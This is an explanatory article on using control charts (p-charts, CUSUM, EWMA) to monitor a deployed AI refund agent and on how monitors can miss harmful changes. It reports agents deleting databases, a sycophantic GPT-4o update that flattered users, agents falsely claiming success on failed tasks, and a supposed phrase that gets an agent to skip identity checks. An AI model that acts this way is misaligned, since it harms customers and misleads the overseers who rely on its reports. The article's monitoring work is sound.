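# Designing monitors that flag meaningful changes in AI agent behaviour

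## Control charts and what they can watch in an AI agent

A control chart plots a measured quantity over time, with a centre line at the average and two control limits. Values outside the limits are too unusual to put down to ordinary variation. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s to decide when a production line needs attention. Companies that run AI agents face a similar decision. An agent's results vary from task to task and from day to day, and the company has to choose which variations to investigate.

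An agent here means an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending an email. It chooses each action based on what the last one returned. The full record of its actions and messages on one task is a trajectory. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent finishes. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A monitor is any procedure that reads an agent's behaviour and can raise an alarm, such as a rule that blocks a forbidden command or a control chart of the daily error rate.

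The Australian Government's technical standard requires its agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and their interactions with their environment. It suggests watching for goal drift, failed tool calls and actions outside an agent's permissions. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators of AI systems to collect production data over a representative period, then use techniques such as control charts to detect departures from it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies these charts to simulated groups of agents.

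Settled practice for monitoring deployed AI is harder to find. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and unclear what the plan was once an anomaly turned up.

### Common causes and special causes

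Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell telephone system, sketched the first control chart in a one-page memo in May 1924. Bell had to bury much of its equipment, which made repairs expensive, so its engineers cared about consistent quality. They had also noticed that readjusting a process after every defect made its output more variable.

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, illustrated controlled variation with handwriting. Nobody can write the letter a twice in exactly the same way, because the paper is rough in places, the pencil lead is uneven, and countless other causes play a part. Even a well-controlled quality therefore varies. Yet one person's a's stay within a certain range and remain recognisably that person's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.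 The prediction must include at least an approximate probability that the next value will fall inside the limits.

Common-cause variation is the ordinary variation of a process that has not changed, and it comes from the many causes that act on the process all the time. A special cause, which Shewhart called an assignable cause, is a particular event or fault that changes the process, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of wire. *Quality Control* (1927), a Bell paper from the same years, described the manufacturer's aim as a product whose deviations are no larger than chance can explain.

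Special-cause and common-cause variation call for different responses. If a result on Tuesday has a special cause, it is worth investigating what happened that day. If it reflects only common-cause variation, there is no separate explanation for that day's result, and only changing the process as a whole will improve the results.

Agents show plenty of common-cause variation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can handle the same request differently on two occasions. Requests also vary in difficulty. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so results will look worse on a day with more hard requests even if the agent hasn't changed. There may also be special causes, such as the operator installing a new version of the underlying model or editing the instructions, or one of the agent's tools starting to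 return stale data.

### Control limits for a refund agent

Suppose that an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. Anthropic describes a test for an agent of this type, which has to verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. The retailer's agent handles 50,000 tasks a day. Auditors draw 500 of them at random each day, read the trajectories, check the refunds and mark each task as correct or as containing an error. Over a period of normal operation, 4% of the audited tasks contain one. (The figures are invented, but the refund agent will serve as the running example throughout.)

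The chart for a proportion like this is the p-chart. Its centre line is the average proportion in the baseline, the data from normal operation, and its limits lie three standard deviations either side:

limits = p̄ ± 3 × √( p̄ (1 − p̄) / n )

Here p̄ is the baseline proportion and n is the number of tasks in each sample. The square root is the standard deviation of a proportion under the binomial distribution, which describes the number of "yes" results in n independent draws with the same chance of a yes. For the refund agent, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.88 percentage points. Three times that is 2.6 points, so the limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%.

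The auditors should expect about 20 errors a day, and the chart raises an alarm at 34 or more, or at 6 or fewer. Suppose they find 15 errors on Monday and 26 on Tuesday. Both counts are well within the limits, and an unchanged agent will produce such pairs quite often. But a manager who looks only at those two numbers will see that errors rose by nearly three-quarters overnight, and may well rewrite the agent's instructions. If the true error rate doubled to 8%, a typical audit would find about 40 errors, enough to raise the alarm.

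*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) recounts two justifications that Shewhart gave for setting the limits at three standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that no more than about 11% of the values from a stable process will fall outside the limits. If the plotted values are also normally distributed and uncorrelated, the figure drops to about 0.3%. This is the false alarm rate, the probability that a check raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and it corresponds to an average run length of roughly 370 checks between false alarms. A particular chart's rate can be well above 0.3%, depending on how its data behave. Shewhart put more weight on the experience that the limits worked than on either argument.

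The limits depend strongly on sample size. With 100 audits a day instead of 500, the standard deviation grows to almost 2 percentage points. The upper limit rises to 9.9%, and there is no lower limit because the formula puts it below zero. If n changes from day to day, each day gets its own limits. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a worked example from an English health service trust, pools 1,268 defectives among 1,893 cases over 20 days, an average of 67%. The upper limit varies between about 80% and 83% as the daily sample size changes.

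The formula also makes assumptions that an operator can violate. The auditors must apply the same standard every day, or the chart will record changes in their judgement. The sample must be random. If all 500 tasks come from a single hour, one broken tool may spoil dozens of them together, so the tasks are not independent draws. The underlying error rate must also stay the same from day to day. If Mondays always bring harder requests, the binomial limits omit some of the ordinary variation and are too narrow.

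### From choosing a measure to maintaining the chart

Calculating control limits is a small part of process monitoring. Zwetsloot and colleagues divide it into four phases, numbered 0 to III, and complain that most research concerns Phase II, live monitoring, although people learn most about a process in the earlier phases.

Phase 0 consists of choosing and collecting data, before any control chart is needed. The retailer has to decide what counts as an error (is a correct refund with a rude message an error?), how many tasks to audit and how to sample them. It also has to test the measurement itself, for example by having two auditors mark the same trajectories and comparing the results. It must then exclude data that do not belong to the process. In the paper's machine vibration example, analysts must separate normal running from maintenance periods; the retailer would likewise exclude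 dummy requests sent by its own developers. Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, called statistical quality control "90% engineering and 10% statistics", and Phase 0 requires people who know the process, including managers and those who run it day to day.

In Phase I, analysts study a fixed stretch of past data to learn how the process varies and establish the baseline. Suppose the retailer has 30 days of audits. The auditors found about 20 errors on each of 29 days and 60 on the other, because the payment service was down that day. Including that day would raise the average from 4% to nearly 4.3% and push both limits up. Removing it is justified because the cause is known and the retailer can fix it. But Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that discarding valid data biases the estimates. If the retailer removed days merely because their error counts looked bad, the agent would seem steadier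 than it is, and the chart would later raise false alarms.

Phase II is live monitoring. The retailer plots each day's proportion on the chart as it arrives and follows a written plan after an alarm. Some factories stop the line. The retailer may prefer to keep the agent running while someone checks the erroneous trajectories for a shared cause, or to send large refunds to human staff in the meantime. An alarm achieves little without a plan, which was one of the complaints Rao and colleagues heard.

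Phase III is maintenance of the control chart. Processes change for legitimate reasons, so limits computed from old data may no longer describe an agent's ordinary variation. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly comparing recent data with the baseline, and suggest a rise in false alarms as one trigger for doing so. If the baseline fits poorly, the analyst returns to Phase I, and sometimes to Phase 0. Machine tools may rarely need this, but an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months will need it far more often.

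### Usual and acceptable

A p-chart can show that an agent's error rate has changed, but not whether the rate is acceptable. At 50,000 tasks a day, a 4% error rate means 2,000 customers have a refund mishandled daily, yet the chart will hardly ever raise an alarm as long as the rate stays at 4%. The agent is in control in Shewhart's sense because its error rate is stable, even though that rate is too high.

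The standard for what is acceptable has to come from outside the control chart. JMP's *Work with Control Limits* (2021), a manual page for a statistics program, separates control limits, which the software calculates from the process's own data, from specification limits, which the customer or the design defines. The retailer might specify that no more than 1% of refunds may contain an error. If it drew that 1% on the chart in place of the upper control limit, almost every day would raise an alarm, and staff would look each time for a special cause that does not exist. To meet the specification, the retailer needs a better agent, which may mean a stronger model, clearer instructions or a human check on difficult cases.

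If the improvement works and errors fall to 1%, the chart will raise an alarm, because 1% is below the lower limit of 1.4%. Somebody should investigate this alarm too, since the agent may have improved or a new auditor may be missing errors. If the retailer could tolerate errors in 10% of refunds, a day with a 7% error rate would be unusual but still acceptable.

### A single disastrous act

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Six months later, another agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Many people have events like these in mind when they ask for agents to be monitored, which raises the question of what a control chart would do about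 them.

If the refund agent works normally for 200 days, or ten million tasks, and then deletes the customer database while handling one request, the chart of audited errors will almost certainly not reveal it. The auditors read one task in a hundred, so there is a 99% chance that they miss the deletion. If they do catch it, the day's count only rises from 20 to 21. Clean audits beforehand would also have been weak evidence of safety. Finding no deletions in 50,000 trajectories audited over 100 days is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 6 in 100,000, or three deletions a day at this volume.

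The agent's behaviour may not have changed at all. It may have had a one-in-ten-million chance of deleting the database on every task from the first day. In that case, the deletion is common-cause variation in a process that was always dangerous, and no method of detecting change could have warned of it. The remedy is to alter the system, most simply by removing the agent's permission to delete.

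Suppose instead that an engineer gave the agent administrator access a week before the disaster, and it began using database commands in tasks where it had never needed them. This change would be a special cause, and a chart of the share of tasks that include such commands might have revealed it in time, whereas the chart of refund errors would not.

A chart of records deleted per hour could also register the deletion. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that Shewhart's charts work best for large shifts and isolated outliers, and this one would be enormous. But the alarm would arrive after the records had gone. To stop a disaster that takes nine seconds, a check must read each action before it takes effect and be able to block it or hold it for a human decision. Alerts on single trajectories are faster than charts but slower than these checks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends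 such alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly, together with regular samples for experts to read. These can interrupt a failing task if the failure develops slowly.

Action checks can also miss a rise in the agent's error rate. When the refund agent's error rate climbs from 4% to 8%, most of the additional errors are payments of perhaps $40 or $80 to verified customers who were not entitled to them. Each payment is within the agent's permissions and looks like the thousands of proper refunds around it, so a rule that examines one payment at a time would not stop it. Detecting that the agent now makes twice as many mistakes as it did last month requires counting errors over many tasks.

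## When a detectable change is too small to matter

The more tasks the retailer counts, the smaller the change its chart can detect. Its auditors read only 500 refund tasks a day because careful reading takes time. If the retailer switched to software that graded all 50,000 as well as the auditors did, the standard deviation of the daily error rate would drop from 0.88 percentage points to 0.088. The control limits would narrow from 1.4% and 6.6% to 3.74% and 4.26%.

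If the agent's true error rate now rises from 4.0% to 4.3%, the chart will raise an alarm on about two days in three, whereas the old chart would have done so on fewer than one day in a hundred. The agent makes about 150 extra errors a day in both cases.

A meaningful deviation is both statistically significant, meaning too large for common-cause variation to explain, and practically significant, meaning large enough to justify a response. More exactly, the underlying error rate, rather than one day's figure, must cross a boundary fixed in advance. That boundary depends on the consequences of the extra errors and what anyone could do about them.

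Statisticians' usual terms for the size of a change make it easy to confuse whether the change is detectable with whether it matters. Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that the literature calls a shift small if it is up to one standard error and large if it is over three. A standard error here is the standard deviation of the plotted figure. The same rise to 4.3% is therefore small with 500 audits (0.34 standard errors) and large with 50,000 (3.4).

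### The argument for wider limits

The case against relying on statistical significance alone can be set out in steps:

1. An agent's true error rate is never perfectly constant.
2. Control limits narrow as the sample grows, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks.
3. With enough tasks, then, almost any lasting movement in the rate will raise an alarm.
4. Some of these movements do not justify a response.
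5. So limits calculated from variation alone will raise alarms that nobody should act on, and the designer of a chart must also decide how large a change matters.

Step 2 is arithmetic and step 3 follows from it, so any dispute has to be about steps 1 and 4.

On step 1, Kuiper and Goedhart (2024), in *Optimized control charts using indifference regions*, point to minor seasonal influences and differences between operators. A short baseline can miss these entirely. For example, a baseline from October would miss the harder requests that the refund agent might face every January, when people return gifts that somebody else paid for. Including such movements in the baseline, and setting the limits to reflect the day-to-day spread, helps with movements that come and go often but not with a small shift that arrives once and stays.

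Step 4 is based partly on the effort of reviewing alarms, but responding to them can also do harm. Kuiper and Goedhart note that acting on irrelevant signals makes a process more variable, as Bell's engineers had found. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions each time the rate moves by a quarter of a point is likely to introduce new errors.

### Acceptable, indifferent and unacceptable changes

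*Rethinking control chart design and evaluation* (Woodall and Faltin, 2019) proposes dividing changes into three regions. Acceptable changes should rarely raise an alarm, even if they are real, while unacceptable changes should raise one quickly. Changes in the indifference region fall between these two, and the operator does not much mind whether they raise an alarm.

Richard Freund described acceptance control charts in 1957, and the International Organization for Standardization has a standard for them, *Control charts* (2020). According to the standard, no single line can sharply divide good quality from bad, so the user names two levels with a middle region between them. The chart should have only a small risk α of raising an alarm when the process is at the acceptable process level, and only a small risk β of not raising one when it is at the rejectable process level. The two levels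 and their risks determine the sample size and the position of the limit.

Suppose the retailer decides to leave the refund agent alone up to an error rate of 4.9%, because harder requests push the rate about that far in some months and nobody can do much about it. It wants quick action at 6.6%, which would mean 1,300 extra mishandled refunds a day. Adapted to a proportion, the calculation is:

√n = ( z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀)

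Here p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one. If both risks are 5%, both z values are 1.645. The retailer would then need to audit about 2,000 tasks a day, with the limit at 5.7%. If it wanted quick action at 5.5% instead, it would need to audit almost 15,000, because a narrower indifference region requires a larger sample.

With a 5% risk, an agent whose rate is exactly 4.9% triggers an alarm on one day in 20. ISO considers this tolerable because few processes run continuously at the boundary. An agent could well stay there for weeks after a model update, which is a reason to choose a smaller risk.

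With all 50,000 tasks graded, sampling error is so small that a simpler design is enough. In a reader's comment on Schaeffers's *Beyond the Statistics* (2026), an article about a new car-industry manual on control charts, William Levinson suggests replacing the centre line with a band of permitted averages and drawing the limits three standard deviations outside it. For the refund agent, the upper limit would be 5.2%, so a rise to 4.3% would not trigger an alarm.

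ISO restricts acceptance charts to processes that already perform well against their specifications. This restriction matters for agents because, if an agent already fails its specification, the chart's wider limits would make it flag the failure less often.

### The CUSUM chart

At 500 audits a day, one day's figure cannot reliably separate 4.9% from 6.6%, but several days' figures together can. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines them by adding up successive deviations. To watch for increases, the analyst does the following each day:

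1. Express the day's error rate as a number of standard errors above or below the baseline. Call this Z.
2. Subtract a fixed allowance k, known as the reference value, and add the result to yesterday's total.
3. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit h.

The running total is Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ − k), starting from zero. A mirror-image total, min(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ + k), tracks decreases and triggers an alarm when it falls below −h.

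The reference value, k, determines which shifts accumulate. The total tends to climb when the true rate is more than k standard errors above the baseline, and to fall back to zero when it is less. The standard choice for detecting a shift of size δ₁ is k = δ₁/2. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this gives the fastest average detection of that shift among charts with the same average run length between false alarms.

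The half comes from comparing two hypotheses. Suppose Z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is either δ₀, the largest acceptable shift, or δ₁, the smallest unacceptable one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which measures how strongly one day's result favours δ₁ over δ₀, is:

(δ₁ − δ₀) × ( Z − (δ₀ + δ₁)/2 )

A result above the midpoint of δ₀ and δ₁ is evidence for the unacceptable shift, and one below it for the acceptable shift. The reference value should therefore be (δ₀ + δ₁)/2, so that summing Z − (δ₀ + δ₁)/2 adds up the evidence. The standard chart is the special case where δ₀ is zero, so no amount of change is acceptable.

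For the refund agent with 500 audits, rates of 4.9% and 6.6% are about one and three standard errors above the baseline, so k = 2. With a limit of h = 2.3, an agent at 4.9% triggers an alarm about once every 500 days on average. With 50,000 graded tasks, the same rates would be ten and thirty standard errors above the baseline, so the retailer has to choose its boundaries in percentage points before converting them to standard errors. The table compares the chart for 500 audits with a common default, k = 0.5 and h = 4, over ten invented days.

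| Day | Errors in 500 tasks | Z | Default CUSUM (alarm above 4) | Indifference-region CUSUM (alarm above 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.4 | 4.1 (alarm) | 0 |
| 8 | 33 | 3.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 9 | 32 | 2.7 | – | 1.7 |
| 10 | 33 | 3.0 | – | 2.7 (alarm) |

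Over the first seven days, the error rate averages just under 4.9%, which the retailer has decided to tolerate, but the default chart still raises an alarm. The other chart stays at zero because no day has the 29 errors needed to exceed two standard errors. The error rate then jumps to about 6.5%, and this chart raises an alarm on the third day at that rate. The p-chart from the previous section misses both changes because it takes 34 errors in a day to trigger an alarm.

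### How the charts compare

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart also uses past results, but it takes a weighted average of them instead of adding them up like the CUSUM. Each day's value is Yᵢ = (1 − λ)Yᵢ₋₁ + λZᵢ, where λ is the weight on the newest result, so older results count for less and less. The chart raises an alarm when Y is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. With the common settings λ = 0.2 and L = 3, that limit is 1. On the ten days above, Y would reach 0.9 on day 7 and pass the limit on day 8.

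Kuiper and Goedhart compared the CUSUM, the EWMA and Shewhart's original chart. They set each one to average either 100 or 500 checks between alarms when the shift was exactly δ₀, then tuned the CUSUM and EWMA to detect δ₁ as fast as possible. Comparing the default settings would be misleading, because with no shift the default CUSUM averages 168 checks between false alarms and the default EWMA 560. Part of the default CUSUM's apparent speed therefore comes with more frequent false alarms.

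The only setting to adjust on Shewhart's chart is its limit. To average 500 checks before an alarm at δ₀ = 1, the limit must be raised from 3 standard errors to 3.878, which for the refund audit is an error rate of 7.4%. With that limit, the chart takes about five checks on average, by the paper's formula, to detect a shift of three standard errors, and the CUSUM with k = 2 takes about three.

When some shift was acceptable, the CUSUM detected shifts of δ₁ or larger faster than the EWMA, though usually only slightly. The EWMA raised fewer alarms inside the acceptable region and performed better when the baseline was badly estimated. Its plotted value is also easier to read because it stays in the original units.

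Kuiper and Goedhart also simulated 200 measurements of a product with specification limits more than 30 standard deviations from its average. They added two temporary shifts of one standard deviation and, from measurement 161, a permanent shift of three. The default CUSUM and EWMA charts raised alarms during the temporary shifts. The adapted versions raised no alarm during these and detected the permanent shift at once, while the adapted Shewhart chart still raised one unwanted alarm. They built this example to suit the method, with a very wide margin and shifts that matched the chosen regions.

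The paper's other example, on semiconductor wafers, shows that ignoring small changes can delay detection of larger ones. An apparently lasting shift triggered the ordinary Shewhart chart at observation 43. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 2, the adapted CUSUM and EWMA charts both signalled at observation 45. All of the charts also performed worse on skewed or heavy-tailed data. Wide acceptable regions need good baselines, and the paper recommends around 500 observations when δ₀ is 2. At one point a day, collecting them would take over 16 months, and the retailer may have replaced the model by then.

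### Small changes as clues and as warnings

Many practitioners would object to ignoring any real change. Donald Wheeler, a longstanding advocate of Shewhart's charts, also commented on Schaeffers's article and agrees that the aim is to detect changes of economic consequence. But he thinks the main benefit of a chart comes from finding the cause of a change, because knowing it lets people run the process better. Woodall himself grants something similar in answers he gave with the statistician Annie Dudley for JMP's *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart*. If quality is consistently worse on Mondays, they say, it is important to find out why.

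The refund agent shows how strong this objection can be. A rise from 4.0% to 4.3% could mean that every request is slightly more likely to go wrong. It could also mean that the agent now fails on all 150 or so daily requests about one brand of shoes because somebody deleted the brand's returns policy. That failure would matter to the affected customers, and it would take ten minutes to fix.

ISO replies that people using an acceptance chart can still find and remove causes to improve the process. The chart only separates that work from the decision to interrupt people. Schaeffers, whose company sells control chart software, describes a practical version in which the software records every signal but can withhold the operator's alert when a process has a wide margin inside its specification. Schaeffers mentions a semiconductor customer with 60,000 charts, where staff cannot investigate every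 signal. The retailer could similarly list the rise to 4.3% for a weekly review without calling anyone out. This reply seems right to me only if somebody holds the review. A separate count for each product line would also expose the shoe problem much sooner than the overall rate would.

Ignoring small shifts could also mean missing an early warning of large ones. ISO gives the example of a cutting die that gradually blunts at an unpredictable rate. The risk is modest when drift is slow. If the refund agent's error rate rose by 0.1 points a week, it would take nine weeks to leave the acceptable region and another 17 to reach 6.6%, so a chart would have plenty of time to detect the change.

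Fast growth is more serious. Suppose that fraudsters discover a phrase that persuades the agent to skip its identity check, and that their successes double daily, from 0.1% of all tasks on the first day to 0.2% on the second. With every task graded, the three-sigma chart would probably raise an alarm on the third day, when the error rate reaches 4.4%. The chart with its limit at 5.2% would not raise one until the fifth day, when the rate reaches 5.6%. In those two extra days, the retailer would pay about 1,200 more fraudulent refunds. It can avoid most of this loss by charting payments to unverified customers separately, with a much smaller acceptable shift. An indifference region that suits the overall error rate may be far too wide for a measure that can grow quickly.

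### Who sets the boundaries

Zwetsloot and colleagues say that deciding which changes matter requires input from practitioners. At the retailer, finance staff know what a wrong payment costs, and customer service staff know how many people complain or leave. The engineers who answer the alarms know which causes they can fix, but they should not set δ₁ alone, because a generous boundary would save them work. The statistician converts the agreed error rates into standard errors and reports the required sample size.

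The group should write its boundaries down before monitoring starts, because a boundary is much easier to move after an alarm if nobody recorded it. Bev Daniels, who led a team that managed tens of thousands of control charts, recalls in another comment on Schaeffers's article that managers often wanted to treat real changes as false alarms, which delayed the response.

A rough calculation can test whether a proposed boundary is sensible. Investigating a shift is worthwhile if:

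N × Δ × c × T × q > K

N is the number of tasks a day, Δ the rise in the error rate, c the cost of an error, T the number of days the shift would otherwise last, q the chance that the investigation leads to a fix, and K the cost of investigating. Suppose an error costs the retailer $4 on average, a shift lasts 20 days, and each investigation costs $4,000 and has a one in ten chance of leading to a fix. A rise of 0.3 points then justifies spending only $1,200 on an investigation. Investigating breaks even at a rise of one percentage point, to 5.0%, which is inside the retailer's indifference region. Kuiper and Goedhart warn that such costs are often hard to estimate, so the result is better used to check people's judgement than to replace it.

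High volume makes small changes easier to detect but also more expensive, which weakens the argument for wider limits. If the agent handled 500,000 tasks a day and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even rise would be 0.1 points. The ordinary three-sigma limit, with every task graded, would be 0.08 points above the baseline, so the retailer would have little reason to widen it.

### Errors of unequal harm

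Errors that cost $4 on average can differ widely in cost. Suppose a daily audit of 500 tasks usually finds 20 errors: 14 minor ones, such as a rude message, at $1 each; five wrong amounts at $6 each; and one payment to an unverified customer at $36. If unverified payments rise to five a day and minor errors fall to ten, the total is still 20, so the p-chart doesn't flag a change, even though the daily cost has risen from $80 to $220.

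The retailer can solve this with a weighted score. It multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the cost of one such error, then charts the total for each day. If the errors are rare and independent, the variance of the score is roughly the squared cost of each kind of error times its expected number, summed over all kinds. In this case, the standard deviation is about $39 and the upper limit is $196, so a $220 day would raise an alarm.

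However, unverified payments contribute 87% of that variance, even though they make up only one in 20 errors. The score is therefore skewed, and its false alarm rate at the upper limit is several times what a normal distribution would give. People may also disagree about the weights, since it is hard to say how many rude messages are as bad as one payment to a thief. A separate chart for unverified payments avoids both problems. The audit finds an average of one a day, so an alarm set at five or more would go off falsely on about 0.4% of days, and whoever answers it would know what kind of error to look for.

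## Choosing which variables to monitor

So far, the refund agent's charts have shown the number of errors that auditors found by reading 500 tasks a day. Other measures are available for all 50,000 tasks with almost no extra work, such as how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) the agent used, how long its messages were, and how often it announced that a refund had gone through. A change in these measures may have nothing to do with whether customers get the right refund, even though the large samples give narrow control limits.

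Zwetsloot and colleagues call the choice of variables primarily an engineering decision, and note that customers or regulators sometimes make it. Whoever chooses can check whether each candidate variable changes when harm occurs and stays stable otherwise.

### From tokens to verified outcomes

The table lists the retailer's candidate variables from most to least distant from harm. Embedding distance, in the second row, measures how far today's messages are from those in the baseline. To calculate it, software turns each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages that have similar meanings.

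| Variable | Harmless change that moves it | Harm that may not move it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and response time | The supplier installs faster servers | The agent pays the wrong amount |
| Length, refusals, embedding distance | Customers start asking about Christmas presents | The agent misreads the returns policy but writes its usual message |
| The agent's own status reports | An engineer rewords the closing message | The agent announces a refund that it never paid |
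| A judge's grades | The judge's supplier updates the model | The agent gives a convincing account of a failed task |
| Verified outcomes | A new auditor applies a stricter standard | The errors are too rare for the sample |

Some harms make a distant variable appear to improve. For example, if the refund agent starts skipping its identity check, it will use fewer tokens and answer sooner. Verified outcomes do best on both questions, but someone has to check each one.

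### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A variable can easily change without the harm it seems to indicate, as a dispute in 2023 showed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the first version of the paper, one test asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June model did far worse. Some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

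Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

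Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the model no longer wrote out the reasoning that the prompt requested. Narayanan and Kapoor had used harder composites by removing numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which end in an even digit or a five. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the two teams' conclusions about the March version.

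The paper's programming test is closer to an agent's work. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy problems and counted the answers that ran unmodified and passed the tests. The share fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A monitor tracking directly executable answers would have raised an alarm even though the model had become better at programming.

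Whether that alarm was trivial depends on who uses the code. Someone who copies it from a chat window loses nothing, but a company whose software runs each answer automatically would see nine in ten fail. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's capabilities are intact. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were improving or declining. A company can tell whether a model has become better or worse for its own product, provided its test runs the model's output through the same software that customers rely on.

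Counting every changed answer would have been a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. On a medical licensing exam, 12.2% of answers changed between the two versions of GPT-4, but accuracy fell by only about four percentage points because many of the changes corrected earlier mistakes.

### Harmful changes that the metrics missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most pre-launch tests on fixed sets of questions looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test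 for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release.

The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and users give flattering answers good ratings. The update had also added users' ratings as a reward in training, so training pushed the model towards the kind of approval that the A/B test measured. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The retailer would face the same problem if it charted customer satisfaction, since an agent that approves every refund will please nearly everyone who asks for one.

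A few months later, three infrastructure faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation. Anthropic explained that its tests did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Simon Willison, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

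One of the faults described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) sent requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% at its peak. Even if every misrouted request had produced a bad answer, the overall failure rate would initially have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points. A chart of the share of requests on the wrong servers, which should be zero, would have shown the fault immediately. Because this variable tracks a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself, somebody has to think of that cause beforehand.

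Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of mixed complaints to three changes, each intended to reduce delays or wordiness:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
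- On 26 March, it introduced a change that would discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things.
- On 16 April, it told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after release.

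Charts of response time and message length could have made the first and third changes look like successes. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of token use per session might have helped to find it. Resource use is worth recording because it can help reveal system faults, even though it is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

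### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent usually states whether it has finished a task, so the retailer already has a report on most refunds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often such reports are wrong, using 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and checks the final state of the system against the correct result. When agents failed, they claimed success 45% of the time on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. They did so 3% of the time on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, though the domains differ in other ways.

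Among the eight models, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% to 79%. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, two of the four agent designs recorded "success" after every task they finished, so their status reports could not be used to tell successes from failures.

A chart of admitted errors can still detect a change when the agent's reports are dishonest, provided the agent admits to a steady share of its errors. Suppose the refund agent admits to half of them. If the true error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, admitted errors also double, from 2% to 4%, and the chart raises an alarm. But if the retailer switches to a model that makes twice as many errors and admits to only a quarter of them, admitted errors stay at 2% and the chart shows no change. The models in Advani's data vary widely in how honestly they report, so this is a realistic danger.

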